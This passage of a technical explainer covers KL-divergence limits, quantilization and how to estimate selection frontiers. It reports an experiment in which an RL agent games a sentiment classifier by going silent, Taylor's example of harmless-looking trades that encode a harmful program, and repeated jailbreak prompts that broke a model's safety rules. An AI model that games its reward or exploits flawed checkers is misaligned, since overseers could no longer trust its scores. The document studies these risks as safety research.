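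Replacing the KL limit with a ratio cap does not solve this problem. If the imitator gives the high-scoring behaviour a weight of 2^−Δ, a system can adopt that behaviour without making any course of action more than about 2^Δ times as likely. Taylor's bound still holds, but h has to be the imitator's rate of harm. If Δ is 20 bits, the imitator would act harmfully about one time in a million after E, even if the human never would. Tests on past situations cannot measure this rate because E has not happened yet.

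Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with a real language model, Mixtral 8x7B. The model played a student in a conversation, and a reinforcement-learning agent that started from the same model played the teacher. The agent earned reward when a sentiment classifier rated the student's replies as positive. It had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole 256-token conversation, instead of a penalty.

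With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. This led the student to say nothing either, and the classifier scored an empty reply as neutral, at 0.5 out of 1. The agent used much of its budget on the first few empty replies. After that, silence was the predictable continuation, so staying silent added very little divergence. With 10 nats, the agent did the same less reliably. When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of transcripts, it preferred the untrained model to the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and to the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

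The arithmetic of KL limits suggests that these budgets would restrain little. Making an event certain takes ln(1/h) nats, where h is its base probability. For an event with a base probability of one in a million, that is 13.8 nats, well within a budget of 20. Even a budget of 10 nats would let its probability rise to 76%. Cohen and colleagues also note that e¹⁰ is about 22,000, and they doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data had a teacher who kept saying nothing. If they are right, the agent was further from the humans than from the model. They offer this as a guess, since nobody counted such conversations.

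The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows a system steering an imitator into a simple, unhuman pattern of behaviour with little divergence. The theorem also requires near-optimal behaviour to be simple because it is near-optimal, but the silence in the experiment was simple for other reasons. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the result as bad but not catastrophic.

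They nevertheless prefer KL divergence to total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. A total variation limit of 0.1 would let the probability of a harm rise from one in a million to about 10%. They prove that under such a limit, only the actions that maximize the score become more likely, even when the base policy is perfectly trustworthy. A finite KL divergence at least ensures that outcomes with zero probability under the base policy still have zero probability under the new one.

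Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the imitator with a pessimistic one, which keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the human and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks for help. If the true hypothesis is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the human does. A KL limit or ratio cap measured from the imitator therefore holds at least as strictly when measured from the human. Nobody has a practical way to compute such an imitator for a language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might approximate one, but they are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible.

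### Chi-squared divergence over visited states

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object to the usual KL penalty for a different reason. They want a condition under which raising a proxy score must also raise the true measure. They assume only that the two have a correlation of r on the situations and actions that the base policy produces. With both gains counted in standard deviations under the base policy, they prove that

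true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)·χ²))/r.

The proof uses the proxy minus r times the true measure. Under the base policy, this difference has a mean of zero and a variance of 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which also gives the limit of σ√χ² on the gain, no policy can shift this mean by more than √(1 − r²)·√χ². Rearranging this bound gives the result.

With a correlation of 0.9 and a proxy gain of two standard deviations, the theorem guarantees a true gain of at least 0.49 standard deviations for best-of-27 and 0.27 for selecting the best 5.8%. For tilting, the lower bound is −1.3, so the theorem does not rule out a large loss. If the correlation falls to 0.8, the theorem does not guarantee an improvement for any of the three methods.

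These are worst cases, as with Taylor's bound. If the proxy and the true measure were jointly normal with a correlation of 0.9, all three methods would gain 1.8 standard deviations. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct cases in which a better policy exists but no policy makes the right-hand side of their inequality positive. A designer can therefore calculate the guarantee for a particular system but might not find a system with a useful guarantee.

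*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) describes work by Huang and colleagues, who show that best-of-n over-optimizes an imperfect reward model when n is large and propose chi-squared regularization as a remedy. Chi-squared divergence suits this purpose because it averages the factors by which the outputs' probabilities have changed. An output that has become 1,000 times as likely therefore counts for far more than it does in KL divergence, which averages the logarithms of those factors. For a rare harm, a limit on chi-squared divergence still guarantees much less than a ratio cap.

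Laidlaw and colleagues also change what the divergence compares. The usual penalty compares the actions that two policies would choose in the same situation, while theirs compares how often the two policies reach each situation and take each action there. In one of their test environments, a policy sets insulin doses for a simulated patient with diabetes. The true measure is the patient's health, but the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at every step differs little from the base policy in each action, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

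They compared the penalties in five environments, with five training runs for each setting. The table shows the true measure for three of the environments, where higher is better. The language-model test uses a larger reward model in place of the true measure. Each prompt in that test gets a single response, so comparing actions is equivalent to comparing visited states.

| Training | Glucose (thousands) | Pandemic policy | Language model |
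|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 | −12.26 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −599.0 | −29.57 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on actions | −73.4 | −12.20 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared penalty on actions | −74.8 | −12.29 | 16.94 |
| KL penalty on visited states and actions | −48.9 | −11.73 | as above |
| Chi-squared penalty on visited states and actions | −47.6 | −11.17 | as above |

Penalizing divergence in visited states instead of actions made most of the difference. In the glucose test, it improved the policy from no better than the base to close to the −43.4 achieved by training on the true measure. Switching from KL to chi-squared helped less. Its advantage in the language-model test was 0.13, while results under the KL penalty had a standard deviation of 0.27 across runs. In the pandemic test, a KL penalty on visited states alone produced the best result, −10.24.

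The table also shows each method at the penalty strength that did best on the true measure. A designer who has only the proxy could not choose the strength that way. Laidlaw and colleagues report that chi-squared penalties and penalties on visited states work over a wider range of strengths, which would make a poor choice less harmful.

### Sequences of decisions

The glucose example depends on small changes accumulating over many steps. Selection also accumulates when a system makes a series of decisions. If it selects k times with a ratio cap of c each time, the cap for the whole sequence can reach c^k, or k·log2(c) bits. Similarly, the KL divergence over a sequence is the expected sum of the divergences at each step.

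At 0.1 nats per token, for example, a 200-token response totals 20 nats, which was the larger budget in the silent-teacher experiment. Cohen and colleagues found that when they lengthened the conversation and kept the total budget fixed, empty replies did not become rarer, and with 20 nats they became more frequent. The agent used divergence budget to change its behaviour near the start and kept the change for the rest of the conversation. Cohen and colleagues recommend that practitioners think in terms of total divergence.

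How much the extra selection matters depends on where the harm lies. Suppose each decision has a one-in-a-million chance of harm under the base policy, and the system selects with a cap of 10 at each of 1,000 decisions. The risks add up to at most 1,000 × 10 × 0.000001, or 1%, compared with 0.1% for the base policy. The risk grows in proportion to the number of decisions, but it stays within 10 times the base policy's however long the run. This assumes that the one-in-a-million rate holds in every situation the system reaches, including those the base policy would rarely enter.

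Suppose a harm requires a particular combination of 20 choices, each of which the base policy makes half the time. The base policy produces the whole combination with a probability of 1 in 1,048,576. A system that keeps the better half of its options at each step uses only 1 bit per decision. If the score happens to favour the harmful choice every time, the combination becomes certain. Each choice is only twice as likely as before, but together they use 20 bits.

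Taylor illustrated the danger with a system that buys or sells one share every minute. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the record as a program. Each trade is harmless and ordinary, but the right sequence of trades could encode a dangerous program. Taylor did not expect independent selection to produce this sequence. A designer therefore cannot safely assume that the harm of a sequence is the sum of the harms of its parts.

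The designer can avoid the assumption by selecting among whole sequences, but the gain is smaller. In another of Taylor's examples, a system picks two numbers between 0 and 1, and its score is their sum. The base distribution is uniform, so the average sum is 1. Picking each number separately from the top eighth of its range raises the average to 1.875, but can make a harmful combination 64 times as likely. Picking the pair from the best eighth of all pairs limits that factor to 8 and gives an average of 1.67.

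A task that seems to need little selection at each step can need far more in total than the limit permits. Suppose 100 independent decisions each have a bell-shaped score with standard deviation σ, and their total matters. The total has a standard deviation of 10σ, so keeping the best hundredth of all sequences raises it by 26.7σ, or 0.27σ per decision. A single decision with the same cap of 100 gains 2.67σ. Even tilting needs 200 nats, or 289 bits, to gain 2σ on every one of the 100 decisions.

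Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, developed a middle course known as quantilal control. It applies to a Markov decision process, in which the system moves among a finite set of states and its next state depends only on its current state and action. Kosoy assumes that the harm adds up over the states visited, and that its expected total under the trusted policy has a known limit. The harm may otherwise fall on any states. The best policy against the worst such harm maximizes

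expected reward − η × (the largest factor by which any state becomes more frequent).

Here η sets how heavily harm counts against reward. The formula applies a ratio cap to visited states as a penalty. It would penalize the gradual drift in the glucose example, which a cap on each dose could miss. Kosoy also proved that an algorithm can find the best policy in time polynomial in the size of the problem.

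A small experiment gives some support for quantilizing in a setting with many steps. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes a grid in which one faulty tile shows a reward of 1 but is worth 0, while one, two or four good tiles are worth 0.9 each. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, spent almost all its time on the faulty tile. A quantilizing agent earned a similar displayed reward and a much higher true one, though its results varied far more. Having more than one good tile greatly improved the quantilizing agent's true reward but did not help Q-learning.

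When a harm builds up over many decisions, quantilal control covers it only if the state records enough of the past to reveal it. In the trading example, the state would have to include every purchase and sale so far. The number of possible states would then double each minute and exceed a million after 20 minutes.

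## Estimating the curve from samples of the base model

A designer can estimate the performance curve before training anything, using a pool of outputs drawn from the base distribution and a score for each one. From these, the designer can work out how well best-of-n would perform and roughly where the frontier lies. The estimates are good for weak selection but become unreliable as the amount of selection approaches the most that a pool of that size can measure.

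### Using every subset of the pool

*WebGPT* (2021), OpenAI's paper on a language model that answers questions by browsing the web, gives an estimator for best-of-n. The designer draws N outputs, sorts them by score and averages the best-of-n result over every possible subset of size n. This takes fewer outputs than running best-of-n many times and averaging the results, because each of those runs uses n outputs to produce one number.

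There is no need to list the subsets. An output with rank i, counting from the worst, is the best of a subset only if the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 outputs below it. Its weight in the average is therefore

C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The estimate is unbiased because each subset is itself a fair run of best-of-n.

Suppose a pool of five answers has scores of 40, 50, 60, 70 and 90. Of the ten possible pairs, 90 is the highest score in four, 70 in three, 60 in two and 50 in one. The estimate for best-of-2 is (4 × 90 + 3 × 70 + 2 × 60 + 50)/10 = 74.

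The designer can apply the same weights to another measure of the outputs, while still ranking them by the score. Suppose expert graders mark the five answers 45, 50, 65, 75 and 60, in the same order.

| n | Average score | Average mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 59 |
| 2 | 74 | 64.5 |
| 3 | 81 | 65 |
| 4 | 86 | 63 |
| 5 | 90 | 60 |

The average score keeps rising with n, but the average mark falls after n = 3 because the highest-scoring answer has only the third-highest mark.

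The *WebGPT* team used this method to predict human preferences. They ranked answers with the original reward model and scored them with a second reward model trained on separate data. The predictions were good for n up to 64, but the team expected them to become too optimistic at larger n, since strong enough selection would also exploit the second model's errors.

OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) points out that the same pool of outputs can be used to estimate the curve at every n. The estimates are much noisier for the largest values of n, because a pool of 1,000 outputs contains ten separate sets of 100 but only one set of 1,000.

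### Tracing the frontier

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows how to estimate the frontier itself from base-model samples. The frontier consists of tilted distributions, where β is the strength of the tilt. Here λ = 1/β is the weight on the KL penalty in reinforcement learning, so a small λ means strong selection.

Their first result is an exact formula for the gain. With p as the base distribution and T as the tilted one,

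gain = λ × (KL(T‖p) + KL(p‖T)).

The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence. The proof is short:

1. As in the proof of the entropy inequality, log(T/p) = s/λ − log Z for every output, where Z is the average of e^(s/λ) under p.
2. Averaging over T gives KL(T‖p) = (average score under T)/λ − log Z.
3. Averaging over p gives −KL(p‖T) = (average score under p)/λ − log Z.
4. Subtracting the third line from the second and multiplying by λ gives the formula.

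The formula holds for any distribution of scores for which these averages are finite. When the scores are normally distributed, the two divergences are equal and the formula reduces to the square-root ceiling derived earlier.

It cannot predict anything by itself, because computing the divergences seems to require samples from T, which does not exist yet. But T only reweights the base distribution, so any average under T is a weighted average under p. For any measure m of the outputs, this gives

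gain in m = the covariance, under p, of m and e^(s/λ)/Z.

To estimate the change in average m, the designer weights each output in the pool in proportion to e^(s/λ), then subtracts the plain average of m from the weighted average. The same data give the KL divergence, which is the weighted average score divided by λ, minus log Z. The paper's formal definition of the estimator appears to swap s and m in one term, so the covariance theorem is a safer guide when s and m are different measures.

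The pool of five answers shows how this works. At λ = 20, the weights are 4.5%, 7.5%, 12.3%, 20.3% and 55.3%, and the average score rises from 62 to 77.0. The two divergences are 0.365 and 0.383 nats. Their sum times 20 is 15.0, which matches the gain. Repeating this for many values of λ traces the whole frontier:

| λ | Average score | Average mark | KL divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tilting | 62 | 59 | 0 |
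| 40 | 69.8 | 61.3 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 77.0 | 62.2 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 85.6 | 61.6 | 1.42 |
| Close to 0 | 90 | 60 | 2.32 |

If the target is an average score of 80, the designer adjusts λ until the weighted average reaches 80. This happens at about λ = 15.9, where the KL divergence is 0.77 bits, the smallest divergence with which any method can reach the target.

The designer can estimate the ratio cap from the same pool. At λ = 15.9, the top answer becomes 3.2 times as likely (1.68 bits). Quantile selection reaches 80 by keeping the best two of the five answers, which makes each 2.5 times as likely (1.32 bits). To estimate the selection required under a ratio cap, the designer therefore only has to average the top fraction of the pool and shrink that fraction until the average meets the target.

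### Tests on summarization and safety

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried their estimators on two tasks. In one, a Pythia model with a billion parameters summarized Reddit posts. In the other, Zephyr-7B answered prompts designed to elicit harmful responses, and a reward model scored its answers for safety. They drew 10,000 responses per prompt and varied λ from 0.01 to 10.

They compared the estimated frontier with best-of-n, for n up to 10,000, and with models trained by three common methods: PPO and GRPO, which are reinforcement-learning algorithms, and DPO, which trains directly on pairs of responses that people have compared. The table gives each method's largest gain in reward within the range of KL divergences that the estimated frontier covers (up to 13.2 bits for safety and 11.5 for summarization). For the trained models, this gain is the best result from a search over many settings.

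| Method | Safety | Summarization |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated frontier | 2.764 | 0.387 |
| Best-of-n | 2.722 | 0.385 |
| GRPO | 2.117 | 0.282 |
| PPO | 2.084 | 0.214 |
| DPO | 1.690 | 0.218 |

The PPO figure for summarization comes from a noisy run that was excluded from the main comparison. Without the two noisiest runs, the best figure was 0.187.

At every divergence, best-of-n stayed close to the frontier and the trained models fell well below it. A trained model will therefore probably need a larger KL divergence to reach a target than the estimated frontier indicates, if it gets there at all.

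The close agreement at the far end of the curve is weaker evidence than the agreement at low and moderate divergences. As λ approaches zero, all the weight moves to the best response in the pool, so with 10,000 samples the estimated frontier ends at the average result of best-of-10,000, even if the true frontier is higher. For example, if scores are normally distributed, the best of 10,000 draws averages 3.85 standard deviations above the mean, while the true frontier at the corresponding KL divergence is 4.29 standard deviations above it.

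### How far a pool can reach

Reweighting a pool of n samples cannot give a KL divergence above log2(n) bits, the value when one sample has all the weight. The limit is 2.32 bits for five samples, 9.97 for 1,000 and 13.3 for 10,000. Monteiro Paes and colleagues saw this in tests with 10 or 100 samples per prompt, where the estimated frontier was too low and ended early. Their curves for 1,000 and 10,000 samples nearly coincided over most of the range.

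For a single prompt, accuracy declines long before the pool reaches that limit. Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive the variance of their estimators, and for a bell-shaped score their formula gives the gain a standard error of

σ × √((e^(2K)(1 + 2K) − 1)/n),

where K is the KL divergence in nats. Each extra nat multiplies the number of samples needed by roughly seven:

| KL divergence (bits) | Gain in σ | Samples for a standard error of 10% of the gain |
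|---|---|---|
| 1.44 | 1.41 | 1,100 |
| 2.89 | 2.00 | 6,800 |
| 4.33 | 2.45 | 47,000 |
| 5.77 | 2.83 | 340,000 |

Averaging over many prompts reduces this random error, which helps explain why 1,000 samples per prompt were enough in the tests. Even after averaging, a small pool still tends to underestimate the frontier.

At high divergences, the subset average is much less noisy than reweighting. Best-of-403 has a KL divergence of 7.21 bits, and a pool of 10,000 samples contains 24 separate sets of 403, which is enough to estimate its gain on a bell-shaped score to within about 3%. Reweighting would need over two million samples to get within 10% at the same divergence. Since best-of-n usually comes close to the frontier, a designer can use its curve at high divergences as a slightly low estimate of the frontier.

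Neither method can account for outputs missing from the pool. An output that the base model produces once in 10,000 draws is absent from about 90% of pools of 1,000. If such outputs score far above everything else, the estimated curve will be too low for strong selection. Extending the curve beyond log2(n) bits therefore requires an assumption about the tail of the score distribution, such as the bell-shaped or exponential tails considered earlier.

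### When the score contains errors

The covariance formula can also show how much an inaccurate score reduces performance. Monteiro Paes and colleagues write the proxy score as the true measure plus an error, so tilting by the proxy is the same as tilting by the true measure and then by the error. If the proxy overrates an output by d, that output's probability is multiplied by an extra e^(d/λ) relative to outputs that the proxy scores correctly. This factor is 2.7 when λ equals d and 148 when λ is a fifth of d, so an error that hardly matters under weak selection can dominate under strong selection.

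Averaging several reward models helps if their errors are independent and cancel out on average. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the loss in true reward then shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of models. If the models share a mistake, the average converges on that mistake. This is a realistic worry because developers often build all of them from the same base model.

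Standard training data can also leave large errors undetected. Developers usually train reward models only to predict which of two responses people preferred. If people only compared cautious answers with other cautious answers, and direct answers with other direct answers, a reward model could add any constant to the score of every direct answer without fitting the data any worse. If that constant were positive, selection would favour direct answers for no good reason, and increasingly so as λ fell.

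A designer can look for such problems before training. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest scoring one pool with each candidate reward model and with a trusted measure, then comparing how much each candidate would improve the trusted measure. The warning sign is the pattern in the five-answer example, where the marks peak at 62.2 and then decline while the score keeps rising.

### Tasks that are passed or failed

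For a task that is passed or failed, the whole performance curve depends on a single number, the base model's pass rate p. Reaching 100% takes log2(1/p) bits, as shown earlier. To raise the pass rate to t instead of 100%, the passing outputs must become t/p times as likely on average, so

required selection = log2(t/p) bits.

Raising the success rate from 1% to 90% needs a ratio cap of 90, or 6.49 bits. The KL divergence is lower, at 5.51 bits. With a perfect checker, best-of-n fails only if all n draws fail. The probability of that is (1 − p)^n, where p is the base model's success rate, so reaching 90% from 1% takes about 229 draws.

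The number of draws overstates the selection in this case. Best-of-229 can make an output up to 229 times as likely, but here all passing outputs tie for first place and share the increase, so each becomes only 90 times as likely. If ties are broken uniformly at random, quantile selection, best-of-n and tilting all produce the same distribution at a given pass rate, because each multiplies the probability of every passing output by one factor and that of every failing output by another.

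In the running example, the designer may use 6.64 bits, a factor of 100. This can raise a pass rate of 1% to 100%, but a pass rate of 0.1% only to 10%.

A pool with no passes still puts an upper bound on the pass rate. If 300 attempts in a row fail, the designer can be 95% confident that the pass rate is below 1%, and therefore that reliable success needs more than 6.64 bits. The failures do not show how much more it needs, and the pass rate could be zero.

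These calculations assume the checker is right. Suppose the base model solves a problem 1% of the time and the checker wrongly accepts 1% of failures. About half of the accepted outputs are wrong, and further selection with the same checker cannot reduce that share. If the model solves the problem only 0.1% of the time, about 91% of the accepted outputs are wrong.

### Repeated-sampling curves

In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues drew up to 10,000 samples per problem on mathematics and programming tasks. They measured how coverage, the share of problems that at least one sample solves, grows with the number of samples. The models were far weaker than current ones, but researchers still use the data to test prediction methods.

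Coverage rose steadily as the number of samples increased over several orders of magnitude. Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of competitive programming problems with one sample and 7.1% with 10,000. On a benchmark of real software issues, a DeepSeek model solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The Pythia models solved none of the competitive programming problems even with 10,000 samples, so for them the data give only a lower bound on the required selection.

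Brown and colleagues plotted the curves against the logarithm of the number of samples and found that those for models of the same family had similar shapes, differing mainly by a sideways shift. Moving to a stronger model in the family therefore saves roughly the same number of bits at every level of coverage.

Coverage measures what a perfect checker would achieve. On the MATH benchmark of competition problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct covered 82.9% of problems with 100 samples and 98.44% with 10,000. When Brown and colleagues picked one answer without knowing the solution, using a majority vote or a reward model, the largest improvement over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%. A designer with only those tools would gain almost nothing from the 6.6 bits of selection added by going from 100 to 10,000 samples.

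#### Why the average follows a power law

For any single problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. At a pass rate of 1%, this chance halves with every 69 further attempts. Coverage averaged over problems improves much more slowly. Brown and colleagues found that exp(−a·k^(−b)), where k is the number of samples and a and b are positive constants, fits many of the coverage curves well.

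Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain the difference in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* As k grows, the easier problems get solved and the remaining failures come from harder ones. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that average failure falls as k^(−b) if the density of pass rates near zero behaves like p^(b−1), and that the converse holds under mild conditions. They confirmed the exponential pattern for individual problems on MATH and for individual prompts designed to make a model break its safety rules. Llama 3 8B broke its rules on every prompt within the allowed number of attempts. It had no tail of very hard prompts, and its average failure rate fell faster than any power law.

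*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for any distribution of pass rates that follows a power law near zero. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) calculates that if the failure rate with k samples falls as k^(−b), halving it takes 2^(1/b) times as many samples, or 1/b more bits. With b = 0.25, each halving takes 4 more bits.

*DecompRL* (2026) suggests a way to read these curves in bits of selection. A problem with pass rate p takes 1/p attempts on average, or log2(1/p) bits, so coverage at k samples is roughly the share of problems that need at most log2(k) bits. By this reading, about 83% of the MATH problems needed at most 6.64 bits for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, while about 93% of the programming problems needed more than 13 bits for Gemma-2B.

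#### Predicting coverage beyond the data

Sampling thousands of times per problem takes a lot of compute, so researchers have tried to extend curves from smaller samples, commonly by fitting a straight line to log-log data. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, list several flaws in this method, including that the points on the curve all come from the same samples, so their errors are not independent, and that the power law may only begin to hold at values of k beyond the data. In their tests, the fitted lines often predicted pass rates above 100%.

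They instead fit a beta distribution, a flexible two-parameter curve, to the pass rates of the individual problems, and draw most of their samples on the problems with the fewest successes. On the data from Brown and colleagues and a similar dataset, this gave the most accurate predictions for up to 1,000 attempts. They caution that they could not test the method over the several further orders of magnitude across which AI companies need to predict behaviour.

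Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that the difficulty is more basic than the choice of curve, because n attempts per problem generally don't determine what fraction of problems would be solved with more than n, however many problems are tested. Suppose each problem gets one attempt and half the attempts succeed. Every problem might have a pass rate of 50%, or half the problems might always be solved and the rest never. Ten attempts per problem would solve 99.9% of problems in the first case and 50% in the second, but testing more problems once each would never reveal which case is true.

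They measured its size using the 10,000-sample data. The table shows the share of problems still unsolved after 1,000 attempts, and the range of values consistent with the results expected from an unlimited number of similar problems at 16 or 64 attempts each.

| Model and benchmark | Unsolved after 1,000 | Range from 16 attempts | Range from 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, MATH | 6.7% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 6.6% to 6.8% |
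| Llama-3-70B, MATH | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| Llama-3-70B, school mathematics | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% |
| Llama-3-70B, programming | 71.3% | 50.3% to 77.5% | 71.3% |

Here, 64 attempts were enough to predict the result of 1,000 attempts quite closely, but only with unlimited problems. The prediction is far less certain on real benchmarks with 100 to 150 problems.

A poor choice of curve can also make the estimate badly wrong. Singh and Singh fitted a beta distribution to the school mathematics results, which predicted a failure rate of 0.001% after 1,000 attempts, about 200 times too low. Nearly all the real failures came from one problem, which the model solved 13 times in 10,000 attempts, while it solved every other problem more than 20% of the time. A smooth curve fitted to the easy problems could not account for this exception. Underestimating the failure rate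 is dangerous for a designer because it makes a task seem to need less selection than it does.

### Variation between prompts

An average pass rate can hide most of the selection a task needs. Suppose a model solves each problem in one half of a task 50% of the time and each problem in the other half 0.1% of the time. The average pass rate is about 25%, which would imply that reliable success needs 2 bits of selection. Each problem in the easy half needs 1 bit, and each problem in the hard half needs 9.97 bits.

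The same mistake affects predictions of coverage. If every problem had a 25% pass rate, eight attempts would solve 90% of them. With the real mixture, eight attempts solve 50%, and reaching 90% takes about 1,600. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) makes the general point that replacing varied difficulty with its mean overestimates how well repeated attempts work. A designer should first calculate how much selection each problem needs, then look at the whole distribution of results.

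Continuous scores raise a similar problem. When a designer traces the frontier with one value of λ, prompts whose scores vary more receive more selection. Suppose scores are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 on one prompt and 3 on another. At λ = 2, the KL divergences are 0.18 and 1.62 bits, and the gains are 0.5 and 4.5 points. The averages, 0.90 bits and 2.5 points, are far from the values for either prompt.

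How much this matters for safety depends on which prompts produce harmful outputs. In the pass-or-fail example, selecting until success is certain makes outputs up to 2 times as likely on easy problems and up to 1,000 times as likely on hard ones. The overall rate of harm can therefore rise by a factor of 501 if the base model's harmful outputs are spread evenly over both halves, or 1,000 if they all occur on the hard problems. A designer who doesn't know how they are distributed has to use the larger figure.

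Methods that save computation can make this concentration worse. *ABoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2025) reports that reward distributions differ between prompts, and uses a few initial samples from each to decide where further sampling would help most. In its simplest example, two prompts with pass rates of 95% and 5% share 50 draws. Giving each prompt 25 draws solves 1.72 prompts on average. Taking 10 draws from each, then spending the other 30 on whichever prompt is still unsolved, raises this to 1.87. But the harder prompt can now receive 40 draws instead of 25, so its worst-case limit rises from 4.64 to 5.32 bits, even though the total number of draws is the same.

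## What reinforcement-learning runs show about divergence

Even before any training, samples from a base model show how much selection a task needs. A reinforcement-learning run provides further evidence through its checkpoints, the copies of the model that developers save during training. Plotting each checkpoint's average reward against its KL divergence from the starting model gives a curve. The curve shows how much divergence one training method produced in reaching each level of reward, but the task itself may need much less.

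### Measuring the divergence of a checkpoint

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of the answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Its logarithm is therefore a sum, which makes the KL divergence easy to estimate:

1. Sample answers from the checkpoint.
2. For each token, take the logarithm of the checkpoint's probability divided by the starting model's probability in the same context.
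3. Add up these logarithms over the whole answer.
4. Average the totals over many answers.

Suppose training has made the first token of a three-token answer twice as likely, left the second unchanged, and made the third 0.8 times as likely. The logs of these ratios add up to 0.47 nats, so the whole answer has become 1.6 times as likely. The largest such total in the sample gives a rough lower bound on the worst-case number of bits, although the probability of rarer answers may have grown by a larger factor.

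Training code may use a different per-token formula. *iGRPO* (2026), which describes a method for training models to reason, uses ρ − ln ρ − 1, where ρ is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the current model's. For a token that has become twice as likely, this gives 0.19 instead of 0.69. The two formulas agree on average, because ρ averages 1 over tokens drawn from the current model, but the *iGRPO* formula is never negative.

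At 0.01 nats per token, the total divergence is 1.3 nats for a 128-token reply and 100 nats for a 10,000-token chain of reasoning. The measured divergence depends on the reference model too. Many algorithms also compare the current model with the version that generated the latest batch of answers, which keeps each update small but does not measure the distance from the base model.

### Reward and the square root of KL

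In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) trained models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The reward came from a preference model, which predicts which of two replies people would prefer. For much of training, the reward rose roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence, so doubling the gain took about four times the divergence.

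The KL divergence typically stayed below 100 nats, with replies capped at 128 tokens, or 32 in some experiments. When all the models used the same preference model, their lines were roughly parallel. The slope in points of reward means little for another task because each preference model has its own scale. Dividing the reward by σ, the standard deviation of scores under the starting model, makes slopes comparable. If those scores are normally distributed, the ceiling σ√(2·KL) then has a slope of 1.41 against √KL. A run with a slope of 0.71 would be using four times the minimum divergence needed for its gain in reward.

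Bai and colleagues explain the straight line with a small-change argument. If training changes the distribution by a small amount ε, the reward changes in proportion to ε and the KL divergence in proportion to ε², so the reward is linear in the square root of the divergence. They infer that most of the training stayed in the region where this approximation holds. But exponentially tilting a bell-shaped distribution of scores gives a straight line at any distance, so the line alone does not show that the changes were small.

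They also guessed that the line might be an upper bound on reward. The entropy inequality gives a bound of that shape, but a particular run can fall well below it. They also suggested predicting a large model's result from its starting score and the slope for a small model. This would save a great deal of computing, though some of their smaller models were unstable and they had to stop some runs early.

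### What the run spent and what the task needed

For a task that is passed or failed, we can separate the necessary divergence from the rest. Let p be the base model's pass rate and t the trained model's. The KL divergence of the trained model is exactly the sum of three terms:

- t·ln(t/p) + (1 − t)·ln((1 − t)/(1 − p)), for the change in the pass rate;
- t × the divergence between the two models' passing answers;
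- (1 − t) × the divergence between their failing answers.

Only the change in the pass rate is necessary. The other terms cover everything else that training altered, such as tone, layout and length.

Suppose the base model passes 25% of the time and training raises this to 100%. The task needs ln 4 = 1.39 nats of selection, or 2 bits. Now suppose training also makes every answer open with a short summary, which only one in a thousand of the base model's passing answers did. This adds 6.91 nats, or about 10 bits, bringing the run's total divergence to about 12 bits. A designer who used that total as the selection the task needs would overestimate it by about 10 bits.

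The extra divergence still matters if the designer deploys the trained model, because training has made each of its answers 4,000 times as likely, and one of them could be harmful. Sampling from the base model and discarding failures would use only the 2 bits.

Different algorithms also reach the same reward at different KL divergences. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) plots reward against KL divergence for a standard method and a variant that spreads the reward over the tokens of an answer. The variant got a higher reward at almost every divergence. The standard method's divergence rose too far and then fell as training settled, so its curve bent back into a hook. Reading the required divergence off the outer part of the hook would overestimate it, even for that algorithm.

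A single run is also noisy. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) varied the strength of the KL penalty and plotted each run's final reward against its divergence. Reward did not rise steadily with divergence, which the paper attributes to noise in training.

A plateau also doesn't show that a target is out of reach. Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) divided a fixed total reward among the answers to each prompt in *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, so a correct answer received less when most of the others were also correct. This raised final accuracy by up to 12.5 points on one mathematics benchmark and 10 on two others. In the earlier comparison of PPO, GRPO and DPO with the estimated frontier, trained models also performed well below what was possible.

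A reinforcement-learning run gives an upper limit on the KL divergence needed to reach a target, because the minimum cannot exceed the divergence of a trained model that reaches it.

### How far reinforcement learning and fine-tuning move a model

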